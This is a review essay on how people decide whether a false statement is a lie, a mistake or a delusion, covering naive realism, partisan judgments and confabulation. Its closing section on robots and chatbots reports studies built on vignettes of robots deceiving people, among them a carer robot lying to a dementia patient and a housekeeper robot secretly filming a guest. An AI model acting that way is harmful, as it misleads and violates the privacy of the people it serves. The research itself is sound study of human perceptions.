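Pronin, Gilovich and Ross (2004) argue in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder* that if I believe I see things as they are, I expect other reasonable people with the same information to see them the same way. When somebody doesn't, I can't attribute her response to the facts, because I think the facts call for mine. So I look for the explanation in her, perhaps in a trait such as selfishness or a bias that distorts her view. Gustav Ichheiser made the same point in 1949, writing that we explain such disagreements by "some basic intellectual and moral defect" in the other person.

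The weak point in this reasoning is the phrase "with the same information", because the woman may not have heard about the closure. A naive realist can accept that some people are uninformed, but he has to notice that he knows something she might not. That is hard when he is looking straight at the barrier. The closure seems like an obvious fact, and it takes some imagination to see it as information he got five minutes ago by driving to the river.

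In the Bayesian example, this mistake makes $m$ too small. Suppose the council put up the barrier an hour ago and 30% of local people haven't heard. If none of them has a motive to mislead, the probability that someone who says the bridge is open is lying is about 5%. A driver who thinks the closure is obvious, and that only 1% could be mistaken, will put that probability at 69%. He has reasoned correctly from a bad estimate, which may be why such accusations feel so well founded to the people who make them.

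"She must have known" is sometimes a good argument. A man who gives the wrong date of birth for himself on a form may have made a slip, but he almost certainly knows when he was born. A minister who misstates the contents of a letter she signed yesterday probably knows what it said. The inference is as good as the listener's evidence that the speaker had access to the fact, and there is often such evidence, like an email or a signature. Naive realism becomes a problem when listeners rely on their own certainty instead.

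### Seeing bias in other people

A listener who has ruled out ignorance needs another explanation for the error, and bias is an easy one to find. Pronin and colleagues argue that people readily detect or infer biases in others while denying the same biases in themselves, a pattern the researchers call the bias blind spot. In politics, a partisan can always say that his opponents are following their own interests or giving in to their friends, or that the media have brainwashed them.

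Vanity may be part of the reason, but Pronin and colleagues think that an innocent mistake about introspection also contributes. In their example, someone wonders whether he likes Jane's plan for the sales team only because he finds her warm and enthusiastic. He checks his own thoughts, finds sound reasons for liking the plan and no sign of bias, and concludes that he is not biased. But introspection doesn't usually reveal biases, so he would probably have found no sign of one even if he were biased.

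People trust their own introspection heavily and other people's much less. If the woman tells the driver "I honestly thought it was open," he may wonder whether she is lying to him or deceiving herself. If he had made the same mistake, he would expect her to take his word for it.

Some of this difference in treatment is reasonable. The driver remembers what he believed this morning, but he has only the woman's word for what she believed, and a liar would say the same thing. So he has better evidence of his own honesty than of hers. He doesn't have better evidence that he is unbiased, because introspection is much less reliable about why he believes something than about what he believes.

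### Did she do it on purpose?

In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed that people have a more general bias towards seeing whatever anyone does as intentional. She thought that people automatically interpret every action this way at first, even catching a cold, and need mental effort to correct themselves (Brotherton and French, 2015, *Intention Seekers*). When she gave people sentences such as "He set the house on fire", which could describe an accident or a deliberate act, they chose the intentional reading more often if they had to answer quickly. Another team found a similar effect in people who had been drinking, but one attempt to replicate Rosset's studies failed.

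Rosset's proposal seems to conflict with Levine's. *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* (2019) points out that if belief is the default, people need deliberate thought to conclude that someone is deceiving them. If Rosset is right, they need deliberate thought to conclude that something was an accident. A tired driver who has just found the barrier should be slow to suspect deception on Levine's account, but on Rosset's he should be quick to assume that the woman misled him on purpose.

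Effort may not matter as much as Rosset thought. Eisenkoeck, de Fockert and Moore (2024), in *Investigating the effect of cognitive load on the intentionality bias*, note that time pressure also makes people anxious and that alcohol affects many mental functions at once, so they looked for a cleaner way to reduce people's capacity for careful thought. Participants watched a video of a finger moving down on a key and judged whether the person had pressed the key or a mechanism had pulled the finger down. The mechanism pulled it down every time. Some participants had to hold one or six digits in memory while they judged.

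On average, participants called the movement intentional in about 60% of trials, so they leaned towards seeing intentions. But a heavier memory load did not make them lean further. In an online experiment with 323 people, the figure was 59% with no digits to remember, 61% with one and 63% with six, but these differences were too small to show an effect. A laboratory experiment with 42 people found no effect either.

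This counts against Rosset's explanation of the bias more than against the bias itself. It is also a fairly weak test. In the online experiment, people who had to remember six digits did almost as well at it as people who had to remember one, so six digits may not have been much of a load. The load was clearly harder in the laboratory, but each group had only 14 people.

The way people describe actions also limits Rosset's idea. Monroe, Reeder and James (2015), in *Perceptions of Intentionality for Goal-Related Action*, told 56 students about a rich businessman who gives $10 million to a school for poor children. In one version he decides to do it himself. In the other, a group called the Radical Socialists ties him up and threatens to kill him unless he pays. The students rated how intentional his behaviour was from 1 to 7. Some questions described it concretely (did he intentionally write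 the cheque?) and others abstractly (did he intentionally help the children?).

| What he did | Free choice | Death threat |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete, such as writing the cheque | 6.2 | 4.8 |
| Abstract, such as helping the children | 5.7 | 2.4 |

The threat lowered ratings much more for the abstract descriptions than for the concrete ones. Participants seem to have asked whether the man's motive matched what he achieved. A man who wants to save his own life isn't trying to help children, so they did not see the help as intentional. Monroe and colleagues conclude that people see concrete acts as intentional by default and consider motives only for abstract ones. That slightly overstates the result, because the threat also lowered the concrete ratings by more than a point.

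Guglielmo and Malle ran an experiment about a company boss whose new programme harms the environment as a side effect. When the boss said he didn't care about the environment, 82% of people judged that he harmed it intentionally. When he expressed regret, only 40% did.

The difference between concrete and abstract descriptions of an act may explain how Rosset and Levine could both be partly right about false statements. Described concretely, the woman at the filling station said "The bridge is open", and she certainly did so on purpose. "She misled the driver" describes the same act more abstractly, and whether she did that intentionally depends on what she believed and wanted. A careless listener could take the obvious fact that she meant to say the sentence as evidence that she meant to mislead. People who consider her beliefs and motives can avoid this mistake.

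A tendency to see intentions everywhere may also make some people more suspicious than others. Brotherton and French asked students to imagine the scenes described in twelve ambiguous sentences, such as "She kicked the dog". On average, the students imagined a deliberate act for between seven and eight of them. Those who did so more often were more likely to believe in conspiracies, but the correlation was small (0.22) and doesn't show which leads to the other.

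### Political opponents

If naive realism and the bias blind spot work as these psychologists think, their effects should be strongest in politics, where people are often very sure of their views and can easily find motives to attribute to the other side. Glenn Reeder and colleagues reported in 2005 that people who disagreed about the Iraq war attributed selfish motives to their opponents. One might expect the same people to call every false statement from the other side a lie and to see only honest mistakes on their own side.

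The evidence on lying is more encouraging. In *Actual and Perceived Partisan Bias in Judgments of Political Misinformation as Lies*, Reins and Wiegmann report two experiments with 1,040 people, which asked partisans whether politicians who deceived the public had lied. Partisans' answers depended only slightly on whether the politician belonged to their own party, both when politicians stated the falsehood outright and when they insinuated it.

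Participants nevertheless expected their opponents' judgements to be strongly partisan. They also overestimated the bias of people in their own camp, so the mistake isn't simply hostility to the other side, though it resembles the bias blind spot. People seem to overestimate how partisan everybody is.

In these experiments, the politicians were deceiving people. Readers of real news usually have to guess whether a politician knew his claim was false, and a fact-check doesn't settle that, as *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (2023) points out. Partisanship can affect people's judgments more when they have to guess what the politician believed.

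Galak and Critcher (2022), in *Who Sees Which Political Falsehoods as More Acceptable and Why*, left this uncertainty in place. In their first four studies, which had 1,839 participants in all, Americans read a mock newspaper page about Steve Wooley, a fictional state politician. The page reported that he had made a false claim about immigration, the minimum wage or school vouchers. Some participants read that he was a Democrat and others that he was a Republican. They then answered three separate questions:

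- How likely is it that his statement is true?
- How likely is it that he believes it?
- Was it justifiable for him to make it?

The average participant accepted that the statement was false but leaned slightly towards thinking that Wooley believed it. So people who read that a politician has said something false don't automatically assume that he lied. Truth-default theory predicts some of this charity, though participants may also have thought that politicians often believe convenient things.

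Partisanship affected all three answers. It had a large effect on whether people thought Wooley's statement was true, since many of his supporters doubted the newspaper instead. After Galak and Critcher adjusted for this, supporters were still somewhat more likely than opponents to think he believed what he said, but the gap was fairly small and disappeared in two of the paper's five sets of studies. So some people who seem to disagree about whether a politician lied actually disagree about whether his statement was false.

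The most interesting gap was in how justifiable people found the statement. Galak and Critcher adjusted these ratings for what people thought about its truth and about Wooley's beliefs, to allow for disagreement about what had happened. On a scale from −3 (very much not justifiable) to +3 (very much justifiable), conservatives gave a Republican Wooley an average of −0.13, whereas liberals gave him −0.94. Liberals gave a Democratic Wooley −0.22, whereas conservatives gave him −0.75. Each side was close to neutral about its own politician's falsehood and found the other side's unjustifiable.

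This leniency was strongest for falsehoods that supported a party's policies. People were less forgiving when a politician on their own side invented a story about his past or spread a falsehood meant to stop eligible voters from voting. The falsehood about voting could also help the party, so loyalty to one's own side does not fully explain the leniency. Galak and Critcher suggest that a politician who distorts the facts to support the party's policies shows his own side that he is loyal to its goals. His supporters may then trust him to work for them, even if they wouldn't trust him in general.

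Calling a false statement a lie is therefore different from condemning it. A supporter can say "yes, he lied, but it was in a good cause". This could help explain why people overestimate how partisan others are about lying. If a Democrat hears Republicans defending a politician who has said something false, she may assume they deny he lied, when some are only excusing the lie. Reins and Wiegmann didn't test this explanation, but their results are consistent with it.

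### Correcting a lie and correcting a mistake

Deciding that a false statement was a lie affects how people see the speaker, and it might also affect how easily they give up the false belief. People often keep using false information after they have heard and understood a correction, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. Perhaps they would let go of it more easily if they knew that it began as a lie.

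In some earlier studies, people discounted an eyewitness more once they learned that she had a grudge against the suspect, and they discounted a dishonest alibi more than a mistaken one. But in an experiment by Green and Donahue, readers learned either that a report's writer had made things up or that there had been a mix-up. They thought worse of the writer who had lied, but the false report influenced their beliefs equally in both cases.

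Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, tested the idea more directly. They showed 365 Americans a series of tweets about a warehouse fire, one of which suggested that oil paint and gas cylinders had caused it. One group saw no correction. The others saw one of three corrections, which said only that the information was false, or added that somebody had made a genuine mistake, or added that somebody had lied. Participants then answered open questions about the fire, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned the paint and gas.

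People who saw any of the three corrections mentioned the false cause about a third as often as people who saw none. The explanations had no detectable additional effect, and there was no clear difference between those that cited a lie and those that cited an error. In each corrected group, about a quarter of the participants remembered the correction but still mentioned the false cause at least once.

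A second experiment, with 158 people, used the fire story and a new one about a van crash, in which an early report had wrongly said that the driver was drunk. In both stories, what the corrections said about the source of the falsehood again made no detectable difference. Corrections were much more effective for the van crash, but it is not clear why.

These results don't prove that lies and errors are equally easy to correct. The second experiment had only about 20 people in each group, so it could have missed quite a large difference. The first experiment's results are compatible with anything from 44% fewer to 28% more mentions of the false cause when the correction blamed an error rather than a lie. Connor Desai and Reimers also suggest that two effects may have cancelled out. Hearing that the original claim was a lie might make people surer it was false, but it might also make them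 wonder whether the person correcting it is lying too.

Still, the result makes sense, because once somebody accepts that the warehouse held no gas cylinders, the reason anyone said it did has no bearing on what caused the fire. The reason matters when the same person makes another claim. If she lied to protect the warehouse's owner, we should doubt whatever else she says that would protect him, but if she misread a delivery note, we have little reason to doubt her on anything else. A newspaper that corrects her therefore gains no proven advantage by calling her a liar, and if it has only guessed at her motive, it may lead its readers to distrust an honest witness.

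## When is a speaker judged deluded or confabulating rather than dishonest?

A middle-aged man known as DS suffered a brain injury in a traffic accident. Over the next year he recovered his speech, intelligence and nearly all his social skills, but he kept telling his doctors, family and friends that impostors had replaced his parents. "He looks exactly like my father but he really isn't," he told William Hirstein and V. S. Ramachandran, who described his case in 1997. *When Words Speak Louder Than Actions* (Rose, Buckwalter and Turri, 2014) uses DS as a typical example of Capgras syndrome, a rare disorder in which a patient says that a double has replaced someone close to them.

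Hardly anybody who hears DS's whole story would call him a liar, even though the reasoning that the woman at the filling station "must have known" about the bridge also implies that DS must know his own father. He tells the story to everyone, including doctors who may treat him for it. It gets him a diagnosis and no benefit, and someone trying to deceive people would choose a more plausible story. He also repeats it when others give him evidence that the man is his father, whereas most liars change or drop their story once nobody believes them.

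Each of these signs can mislead. The gambler who denied gambling after his wife found the betting tickets also stuck to a hopeless story. Some defendants fake a mental illness to escape punishment, so an outlandish claim can greatly benefit the person who makes it. Sincere delusions can bring benefits too. A man may be happier believing that a president is secretly in love with him, but he would have that comfort even if he convinced nobody else. A liar usually gains only if other people believe him, so a suspicious listener should look for that kind of gain.

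The verdict also affects blame. Bortolotti argues that people are not to blame for adopting a delusion if, among other conditions, they were unable to believe otherwise.

### When ordinary explanations give out

Sincerity alone doesn't make DS deluded, since people who are honestly mistaken are sincere too. In *The Folk Epistemology of Delusions* (2012), the philosopher Dominic Murphy suggests that we call a belief a delusion when we can't find any everyday explanation for it, and so conclude that something has gone wrong in the speaker's mind. Everyday explanations allow for quite a lot of irrationality. We know that people believe things because they want them to be true, or because everybody around them does. These are bad reasons, but they let us understand how somebody came to hold a belief.

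In another paper, Murphy describes a man he calls Ed, who was sleeping rough. Ed heard a tree tell him that the park was a good place to stay. The sprinklers soaked him during the night, and he heard the tree apologise, explaining that trees like water and that it hadn't realised he would mind. Ed accepted the apology and went on his way.

Uduk-speaking people in the borderlands between Sudan and Ethiopia told the anthropologist Wendy James that ebony trees can overhear conversations. An outsider may find this as strange as Ed's story but is unlikely to think the Uduk are ill, because he can see that they learned it from one another, whereas nobody taught Ed that trees apologise. On Murphy's account, the strangeness of a belief matters only as evidence that the person acquired it in an abnormal way.

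A listener judges a speaker deluded after ruling out other explanations, so the judgment is only as good as the list of explanations she considers. A naive realist will quickly run out of other explanations for political disagreement, and may decide that half the electorate is deluded.

Bortolotti (2011, *In Defence of Modest Doxasticism About Delusions*) doubts that Murphy's account covers delusions in general. Delusions of jealousy and persecution are very common and often not puzzling. It is easy to see how a man might come to believe his partner is cheating on him, and a psychiatrist may need to look for other symptoms before diagnosing a delusion. Bortolotti adds that even bizarre delusions lead to behaviour we can understand. Someone who believes he is dead, for example, may stop eating and lie motionless in bed.

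The example of the "dead" man is a weak objection to Murphy's account, because it concerns what people do once they have a delusion, while the account concerns how they seem to have acquired it. The jealousy example is a stronger objection, at least to his account of clinical practice. The account may still fit everyday usage, since neighbours would probably call the man in that example jealous, and only a psychiatrist who knew about his other symptoms might call him deluded.

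Another difficulty is that scientists can partly explain some delusions. Hirstein and Ramachandran suggested that DS still recognised his father's face but no longer had the feeling that normally goes with it. Calling his father an impostor then looks like an attempt to make sense of a strange experience. Bortolotti and Mameli similarly describe delusions without a motive as hypotheses that the person endorses. People who hear this explanation presumably still call DS deluded. Murphy could reply that the explanation comes from neurology and that folk psychology has no place for it. That seems right, but then what counts as a delusion could change as the public learns more neurology.

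### The psychiatric definition

Most psychiatric discussions of delusion start from the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM). Its glossary, quoted in *The epistemic innocence of motivated delusions*, defines a delusion as a false belief, based on incorrect inference about external reality, that a person holds firmly despite what almost everyone else believes and despite obvious proof to the contrary. The definition exempts beliefs that other members of the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept, such as articles of religious faith.

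The manual's current edition also describes delusions more briefly, as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence", according to *I was trying to save the world*, a 2025 study of meditators. *Delusions in DSM 5*, a 2013 discussion on the blog Imperfect Cognitions, pointed out that this description is in tension with the glossary definition, because only the glossary requires a delusion to be false or to come from an inference.

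Critics have objected to almost every part of the glossary definition. A jealous man's delusion can turn out to be true, and Pierre (2026), in *Delusions, Conspiracies, and False Beliefs*, adds that many beliefs cannot be tested. A deluded person may take a strange experience at face value without inferring anything. Not all delusions are about external reality, since some patients say their own organs are missing.

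Even the conviction with which people hold delusions varies. In 1979 Alexander, Stuss and Benson reported an interview with a patient who said that duplicates had replaced his family and his house. He found this unbelievable himself and told the interviewer, "when I tell the story, I feel that I'm concocting a story". Bortolotti cites another patient, who developed a four-step routine for questioning and replacing her delusions. Bortolotti concludes that giving up a delusion is difficult and unlikely, but not impossible.

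The exemption for culturally shared beliefs has drawn the most criticism, because a belief doesn't become better founded when more people share it. The psychiatrist Anthony Storr remarked that we are likely to see a belief system with a few adherents as delusional, but we call an equally irrational one with millions of adherents a world religion. *Derationalizing Delusions* accepts that social influence can produce beliefs as irrational and as strongly held as delusions. But these beliefs tend to weaken or change when the believer's social surroundings change, and sharing them helps the believer belong to a group, whereas delusions tend to cut people off from others.

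In a 1999 study, Emmanuelle Peters and colleagues found that members of two religious movements, Hare Krishnas and Druids, endorsed about as many delusion-like statements as psychiatric inpatients with delusions did, but were much less distressed by them and less preoccupied with them. This supports using something other than irrationality to distinguish delusions from other beliefs.

Murphy's account offers another defence of the exemption. People commonly acquire beliefs from their community, so a listener who hears a strange claim from a member of an unfamiliar religion can already explain why the speaker believes it. She can think the claim false without thinking the speaker dishonest or ill.

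### Do deluded people believe what they say?

DS did not act like a man whose parents were missing. Capgras patients typically keep living with the supposed impostors and don't usually report them to the police. Some philosophers therefore doubt that these patients believe what they say. *Delusions and Dispositionalism about Belief* argues that if we define belief by the standards of folk psychology, deluded people don't count as believing their delusions. Gregory Currie proposed that delusions are imaginings that the person mistakes for beliefs. Jakob Hohwy and Vivek Rajan compare them to perceptual illusions, such as two lines that still look unequal after we measure them and find them equal.

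Bortolotti replies that these critics expect too much of beliefs. Ordinary people also ignore evidence against their favourite theories, hold beliefs that clash and fail to act on what they say they believe. Delusions are usually more irrational than this, but in roughly the same way. If irrationality shows that DS has no belief about impostors, it also shows that the rest of us don't believe many of the things we think we believe.

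She also points out that many deluded people do act on their delusions, often to their own detriment. People who think spies or hostile aliens are after them may move house repeatedly, change jobs and cut off their families, which daydreamers don't do. A patient who says the nurses are poisoning her but still eats their food is harder to explain. Bortolotti suggests that depression or flattened emotions may prevent such patients from acting on their beliefs. This explanation risks counting action as evidence of belief while treating inaction as just another symptom. It would be more convincing if researchers found that the patients who act least on their delusions are also the least motivated in the rest of their lives.

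This dispute makes only a limited difference to whether the patient is lying. If Currie is right, she is wrong about her own state of mind, but she still thinks she believes what she says. *Understanding delusions* similarly describes a delusion as feeling like any other belief to the person who has it. A speaker who believes both that the man is an impostor and that he is her father is a harder case. If she calls him an impostor, she says something she both believes and believes to be false, and the traditional definition of lying does not clearly settle whether she is lying.

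### Confabulation and hallucination

After a stroke that paralyses the left arm, some patients deny that they are paralysed. When a doctor asks one of them to raise the arm, she may say that she has just raised it, or that she is too tired today, though the arm has not moved. She can hardly expect to fool the doctor, who can see the arm, and her denial could harm her if she tries to use the arm to get up and falls. The doctor therefore has good reason to think that she is sincere and is confabulating.

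Her denial could also count as a delusion because, as Bortolotti notes, psychiatrists define both conditions with little reference to their causes. Roughly, a confabulation is an account that a person gives, which may change with the next telling, and a delusion is a belief that the person keeps. Someone can have both, as when a man who thinks the government is persecuting him sincerely "remembers" meetings with agents that never took place.

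People can also come to sincerely remember events they made up. Nautilus' *The George Santos Syndrome* describes research in which students watched a video and then made up events that were not in it. Eight weeks later, they included the invented events in their descriptions of the video more than 60% of the time. Even students who had correctly identified the events as imaginary after one week made this mistake. So a speaker may know that a story is false the first time he tells it and believe it two months later. The American newsreader Brian Williams wrongly claimed to have been in a helicopter that came under fire in Iraq. A Macmillan Learning blog post raises the possibility that he misremembered rather than lied, and his words alone can't show which he did.

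A hallucination is an experience of perceiving something that isn't there, not a statement or a belief. Ed was hallucinating when he heard the tree speak. He also believed that the tree had spoken, but another man could have heard the same voice, attributed it to exhaustion and said nothing false. DS seems to have had a delusion without a hallucination, since he saw his father's face accurately enough to say that it looked exactly like his father's.

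Unlike liars, people who are deluded or confabulating don't aim to deceive. They are sincere, at least in the sense that they take themselves to believe what they say. Someone can base a sincere but false belief on a hallucination. If Ed hallucinates a voice and says "I heard a voice", he describes his experience correctly but is mistaken about where the voice came from.

### How lay people judge these cases

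Most people don't share the philosophers' doubts about whether DS believes what he says. Rose, Buckwalter and Turri told Americans about Don, who has a brain injury and says that an impostor has replaced his wife Katherine. In one version he refuses to eat or sleep with her, and in the other he carries on as before. In both versions, at least 90% of participants said Don believed or thought she was an impostor.

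Participants were more inclined to think Don believed his claim when he repeated it. In both versions of a second experiment, he carried on living with Katherine, but he called her an impostor either once or every day. On a scale from −3 to +3, participants' average rating of whether he believed it was −0.8 when he said it once and +1.5 when he said it daily. In a third experiment, participants tended to agree both that Don thought Katherine was an impostor and that he thought she was his wife.

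Rose and colleagues conclude that people regard such delusions as "stereotypical beliefs". That looks too strong, because when their participants had to choose between "actually believes" and "just imagines", only 63% chose belief. More than a third chose imagining, in line with Currie's view.

A much larger study, *Behavioral Circumscription and the Folk Psychology of Belief* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2017), tested Don's story on 5,788 people in 22 countries. It found that 91% said he believed his claim when he acted on it and 80% when he didn't. The researchers infer that once somebody sincerely asserts something, people disregard what he does. But behaviour matters to some people, and in Guangzhou it changed the figure by 34 percentage points.

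These studies provide little evidence about when people switch from judging a speaker "lying" to judging him "deluded". Participants did not have the option to answer that Don was lying, and they knew about his brain injury before they read what he said. Evidence that they thought him sincere comes mainly from an informal poll of 25 people. A better test would keep Don's words the same but vary whether he had an injury and whether he stood to gain, perhaps by getting out of his marriage. It would offer "lying", "deluded" and "mistaken" as answers.

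Outside the laboratory, listeners don't always know that a speaker is ill. *Schizophrenia*, a study of family caregivers in Baloch communities, found that some relatives at first believed patients' claims about persecution or black magic. One woman's husband said that her brothers had sent someone to kill him. Her father and brothers asked his family why he was slandering them and proposed negotiations. They knew the accusation was false, but apparently didn't find a murder plot between families strange enough to suspect illness. This fits Murphy's account, since they could explain the accusation as ordinary slander and did so.

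There is even less evidence about how lay people recognise confabulation. Doctors are trained to expect that some patients with a paralysed arm will deny the paralysis, and they can see that the arm doesn't move. But a relative who hears a detailed, false account of yesterday may have no reason to suspect a memory disorder, and could easily take the account for a lie.

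## Do people attribute the same motives to robots and chatbots?

The driver could have asked a chatbot about the bridge instead of the woman at the filling station. If it had also told him the bridge was open, he would have reached the same barrier and wondered why the answer was false. He could hardly suppose that the chatbot disliked tourists, but he might call the answer a lie, a mistake or a fault, or blame the company that made the chatbot.

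### A robot at the reception desk

For *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer asked 333 people in the United States about Ken, a receptionist at a London hotel. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. Ken knows that Mary, the manager, does paperwork in her office on Monday afternoons and doesn't want anyone to disturb her. One Monday a guest asks to speak to her. Ken thinks she is in her office but tells the guest she is not in the hotel. His statement is false in one version, where she is in her office, and true in the other, where she has gone out on errands without his knowledge.

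When the statement was false, 92% of participants said that Ken lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75% said the human lied and 64% said the robot lied, a difference that was not statistically significant.

| Participants who said that Ken... | Human, false | Robot, false | Human, true by accident | Robot, true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lied | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
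| intended to deceive the guest | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| actually deceived the guest | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

Kneer shows the results in the last two rows only as a chart, but his regression coefficients imply these percentages.

Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved, from 1 to 7. They blamed the robot about as much as the human, and blamed both less when the statement turned out to be true. People sometimes judge robots and humans differently, though. Kneer cites work by Bertram Malle and colleagues in which people thought it more wrong for a human than for a robot to sacrifice one person for the good of four.

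Kneer concludes that, in this setting, people apply the concept of lying to artificial agents "in just the same way" as to humans. His results for false statements support this well, but those for true statements support it less clearly. Only about 70 people read each of the true-statement versions, so the 11-point gap between how many said the human lied and how many said the artificial agent did is compatible with no real difference and also with one of about 25 points. People were also more likely to say that the human intended to deceive. This difference was statistically significant, and Kneer thinks it probably explains the gap in judgments of lying. But it comes mostly from the human's figure, which was 83% when his statement was false and 97% when it was true. It is hard to see why Mary's errands should make Ken's intentions any clearer, so chance may have produced part of the difference.

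A larger problem is that the story tells readers what the speaker believes. The driver at the barrier has to work out whether the woman knew that the bridge was closed, but Kneer's participants read that Ken "thinks" Mary is in her office. They already had the fact that is hardest to establish about a real speaker. The experiment therefore tests whether people will apply the word "lie" to a robot once they have been told what it believes, not whether they would infer a belief or a motive from a false statement alone.

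Participants did have to infer one thing that the story leaves out, which is what Ken wants the guest to believe. More than three quarters of those who read about the robot decided that it intended to deceive the guest. So people will attribute an aim to a robot when they know what it believes and what it said. But a participant who doubted that robots think anything would have had to reject the story, in which the robot has a man's name and is called "he". The questions about lying and deceiving also allowed only yes or no, so participants couldn't answer that the robot had malfunctioned or that the hotel was to blame for the robot's behaviour.

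The experiment also predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Kneer's participants had to imagine a machine that could talk like a receptionist, but many people now use one every week. This experience might make people more willing to say that a machine lied, because chatbots are so fluent, or less willing, because they have seen chatbots make mistakes that a liar would have no reason to make.

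The setting seems to matter too. Kneer describes another study, which he ran with Elzė Sigutė Mikalonytė, in which people judged a painting by an artificial agent. Even those who accepted that it was art were unwilling to say that the agent had wanted to make a painting or believed it was making one. If people attributed minds to machines in general, they should have done so here too.

### Do people mean it literally?

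Kneer's participants might have been speaking loosely when they said that a robot intended to deceive, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start without believing that cars have desires.

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, tested whether people mean it literally when they say that an AI system knows something. They compared humans, corporations and AI systems, and let participants choose between saying that a system knew something and saying that it "knew" it, in scare quotes. They expected the scare quotes to be popular, and an early version of the paper predicts that people will deny that AI systems "really" have knowledge more often than they will for humans or corporations. According to Kneer, most participants rejected the scare quotes and attributed knowledge to the AI systems about as much as to the humans and corporations.

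Kneer takes this to mean that people literally attribute knowledge to such systems. The comparison with corporations suggests a weaker conclusion. People say literally that an oil company knew about a leak, but few think the company has a mind beyond those of its staff. They may mean only that the information was available to the company and that it should have acted on it. This is close to a light-duty sense of "know", which people can apply to a machine without any view about what goes on inside it.

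Participants were judging a story, which may also have affected their answers. A reader of a detective novel can say "Holmes knew who did it" and mean "knew" in the ordinary sense, because Holmes does know it within the story, even though she knows he does not exist. In the same way, participants may accept that a robot in a story knows things without expecting a robot in an actual hotel to know things.

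Other experiments suggest that people's answers depend on how researchers ask. Kneer summarises a 2019 study by Banks that gave people psychological tests of how they reason about other minds, including the false belief test, which checks whether someone understands that another agent will act on a mistaken belief. People reasoned about robots' mental states roughly as much as they did about humans', but were unwilling to say outright that robots have minds. Marchesi and colleagues, also in 2019, found that people have a considerable tendency to take Dennett's intentional stance towards robots, though less than towards a human. So a person may explain a robot's behaviour by its beliefs but deny, when asked directly, that it has any.

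Kneer argues that this makes little practical difference because people judge and treat robots according to everyday psychology, whatever philosophers conclude about intentions. He is probably right about how a hotel guest would react. But a guest who speaks of a robot's intentions in a thin sense might not infer everything he would about a human liar, such as that it would lie to him again if it had something to gain. Neither study tests whether people make these further inferences about robots.

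### Who is behind the robot?

A robot usually has a maker and an owner, and either might have a motive that the robot lacks. Rosero, Dula and colleagues asked 498 people to judge a robot's behaviour and to explain whether anyone else had been deceptive (*Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, 2024). Each person read one of three stories, based on three kinds of robot deception that the philosopher John Danaher distinguishes.

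In one story, a robot misrepresents the outside world. Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's disease, asks her robot carer when her husband will be home. The robot knows that he died about three years ago but tells her he will be home soon. In another, a robot housekeeper in a holiday rental hides an ability by secretly filming a guest while it cleans. In the last, a robot fakes an inner state. It works in a shop and cannot feel anything, but while helping a colleague, Anita, carry a couch, it says it will be really sore tomorrow. Anita, concerned, tells it to stop and gets somebody else to help her.

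| Robot | Called its behaviour deceptive | Average approval (−100 to +100) | Said nobody else was deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carer who lies about the husband | 55% | +23 | 79% |
| Housekeeper that films the guest | 73% | −75 | 20% |
| Shop worker that complains of soreness | 55% | −39 | 75% |

The carer knowingly makes a false statement, much as Ken does, yet only 55% of participants called its behaviour deceptive. 22% said it was not, and the rest were unsure. The carer's kind motive may have made people reluctant to use a word that sounds like an accusation. Many justified the lie as a way to spare Maria pain or prevent harm. The "not sure" option, which Kneer's participants didn't have, may also have lowered the figure. Rosero and colleagues had no version with a human carer, so we can't tell from their figures whether people would judge a nurse differently.

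Answers about who else was deceiving varied much more. Of the 161 people who read about the hidden camera, 111 named the owner or manager of the property. In the other two stories, at least three quarters named nobody except the robot. Rosero and colleagues suggest that people see some robots as a "vessel" through which somebody else deceives. In their abstract, they attribute this deception mainly to the robot's designers, but only 16 people named a programmer or creator.

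Levine's projected-motive model may explain why people picked the owner. If listeners ask who would have a reason to deceive, the owner of the rental house is an obvious candidate. He might want to watch his guests or guard his furniture, while the robot gains nothing from the film. In Maria's story the lie mainly benefits Maria, so there is no hidden beneficiary. This explanation fits the results, but the three stories differ in many other ways, including the setting, the harm done and whether the robot says anything.

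Some participants objected that a robot is only a programmed machine or cannot deceive. In the shop story, 46 of 166 people said something like this when Rosero and colleagues asked how they would justify the robot's behaviour. Yet 62% of those who regarded that robot as programmed did not name anyone else, such as its programmer, as deceptive. They may have thought that nobody had deceived Anita on purpose. Or they may have used "deceptive" in a sense that doesn't require intentions, as when we call packaging deceptive because it makes a small bar of chocolate look large.

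Kneer worries that if people blame robots for lying, they may put too little blame on those who use the robots for dishonest marketing or political smears. He reports that his recent experiments with Michael Stuart found this effect.

### Deception without a deceiver

The media scholar Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the way ordinary technologies mislead us by design. *Banal Deception & Human-AI Ecosystems* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to ChatGPT. Unlike deliberate deception, banal deception doesn't require an intent to mislead or an ability to reason about what the other person believes. It happens because people tend to trust fluent, humanlike answers without examining them. Designers can encourage this through how they set up the conversation.

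The idea of banal deception lets us say that a chatbot misled someone without first settling whether it has a mind, by defining "deception" very broadly. Zhan and colleagues count any false, inaccurate or misleading output from a language model as banally deceptive. By that definition, a road sign that still reads "Bridge open" after the bridge has closed comes close to deceiving drivers. The term is more useful when designers have made a system sound more certain or more human than it needs to, because we can reasonably ask about the designers' motives.

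Zhan and colleagues surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who had used ChatGPT in the previous six months and had received responses they considered deceptive. The most common complaints were oversimplification (54%) and outdated information (47%), while only 16% reported fabricated stories. Few people would call a friend deceptive for simplifying something or not having heard the latest news. The researchers supplied the word "deceptive" and the list of categories, so the survey doesn't show that users would have chosen that word themselves.

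The survey also asked who was responsible for misleading answers. Half the participants chose ChatGPT's designers or creators, 21% chose ChatGPT itself and 10% chose its users. The question was about responsibility in general, so the results don't show what participants thought the designers had done wrong. Participants could hold the designers responsible without thinking they intended to mislead anyone.

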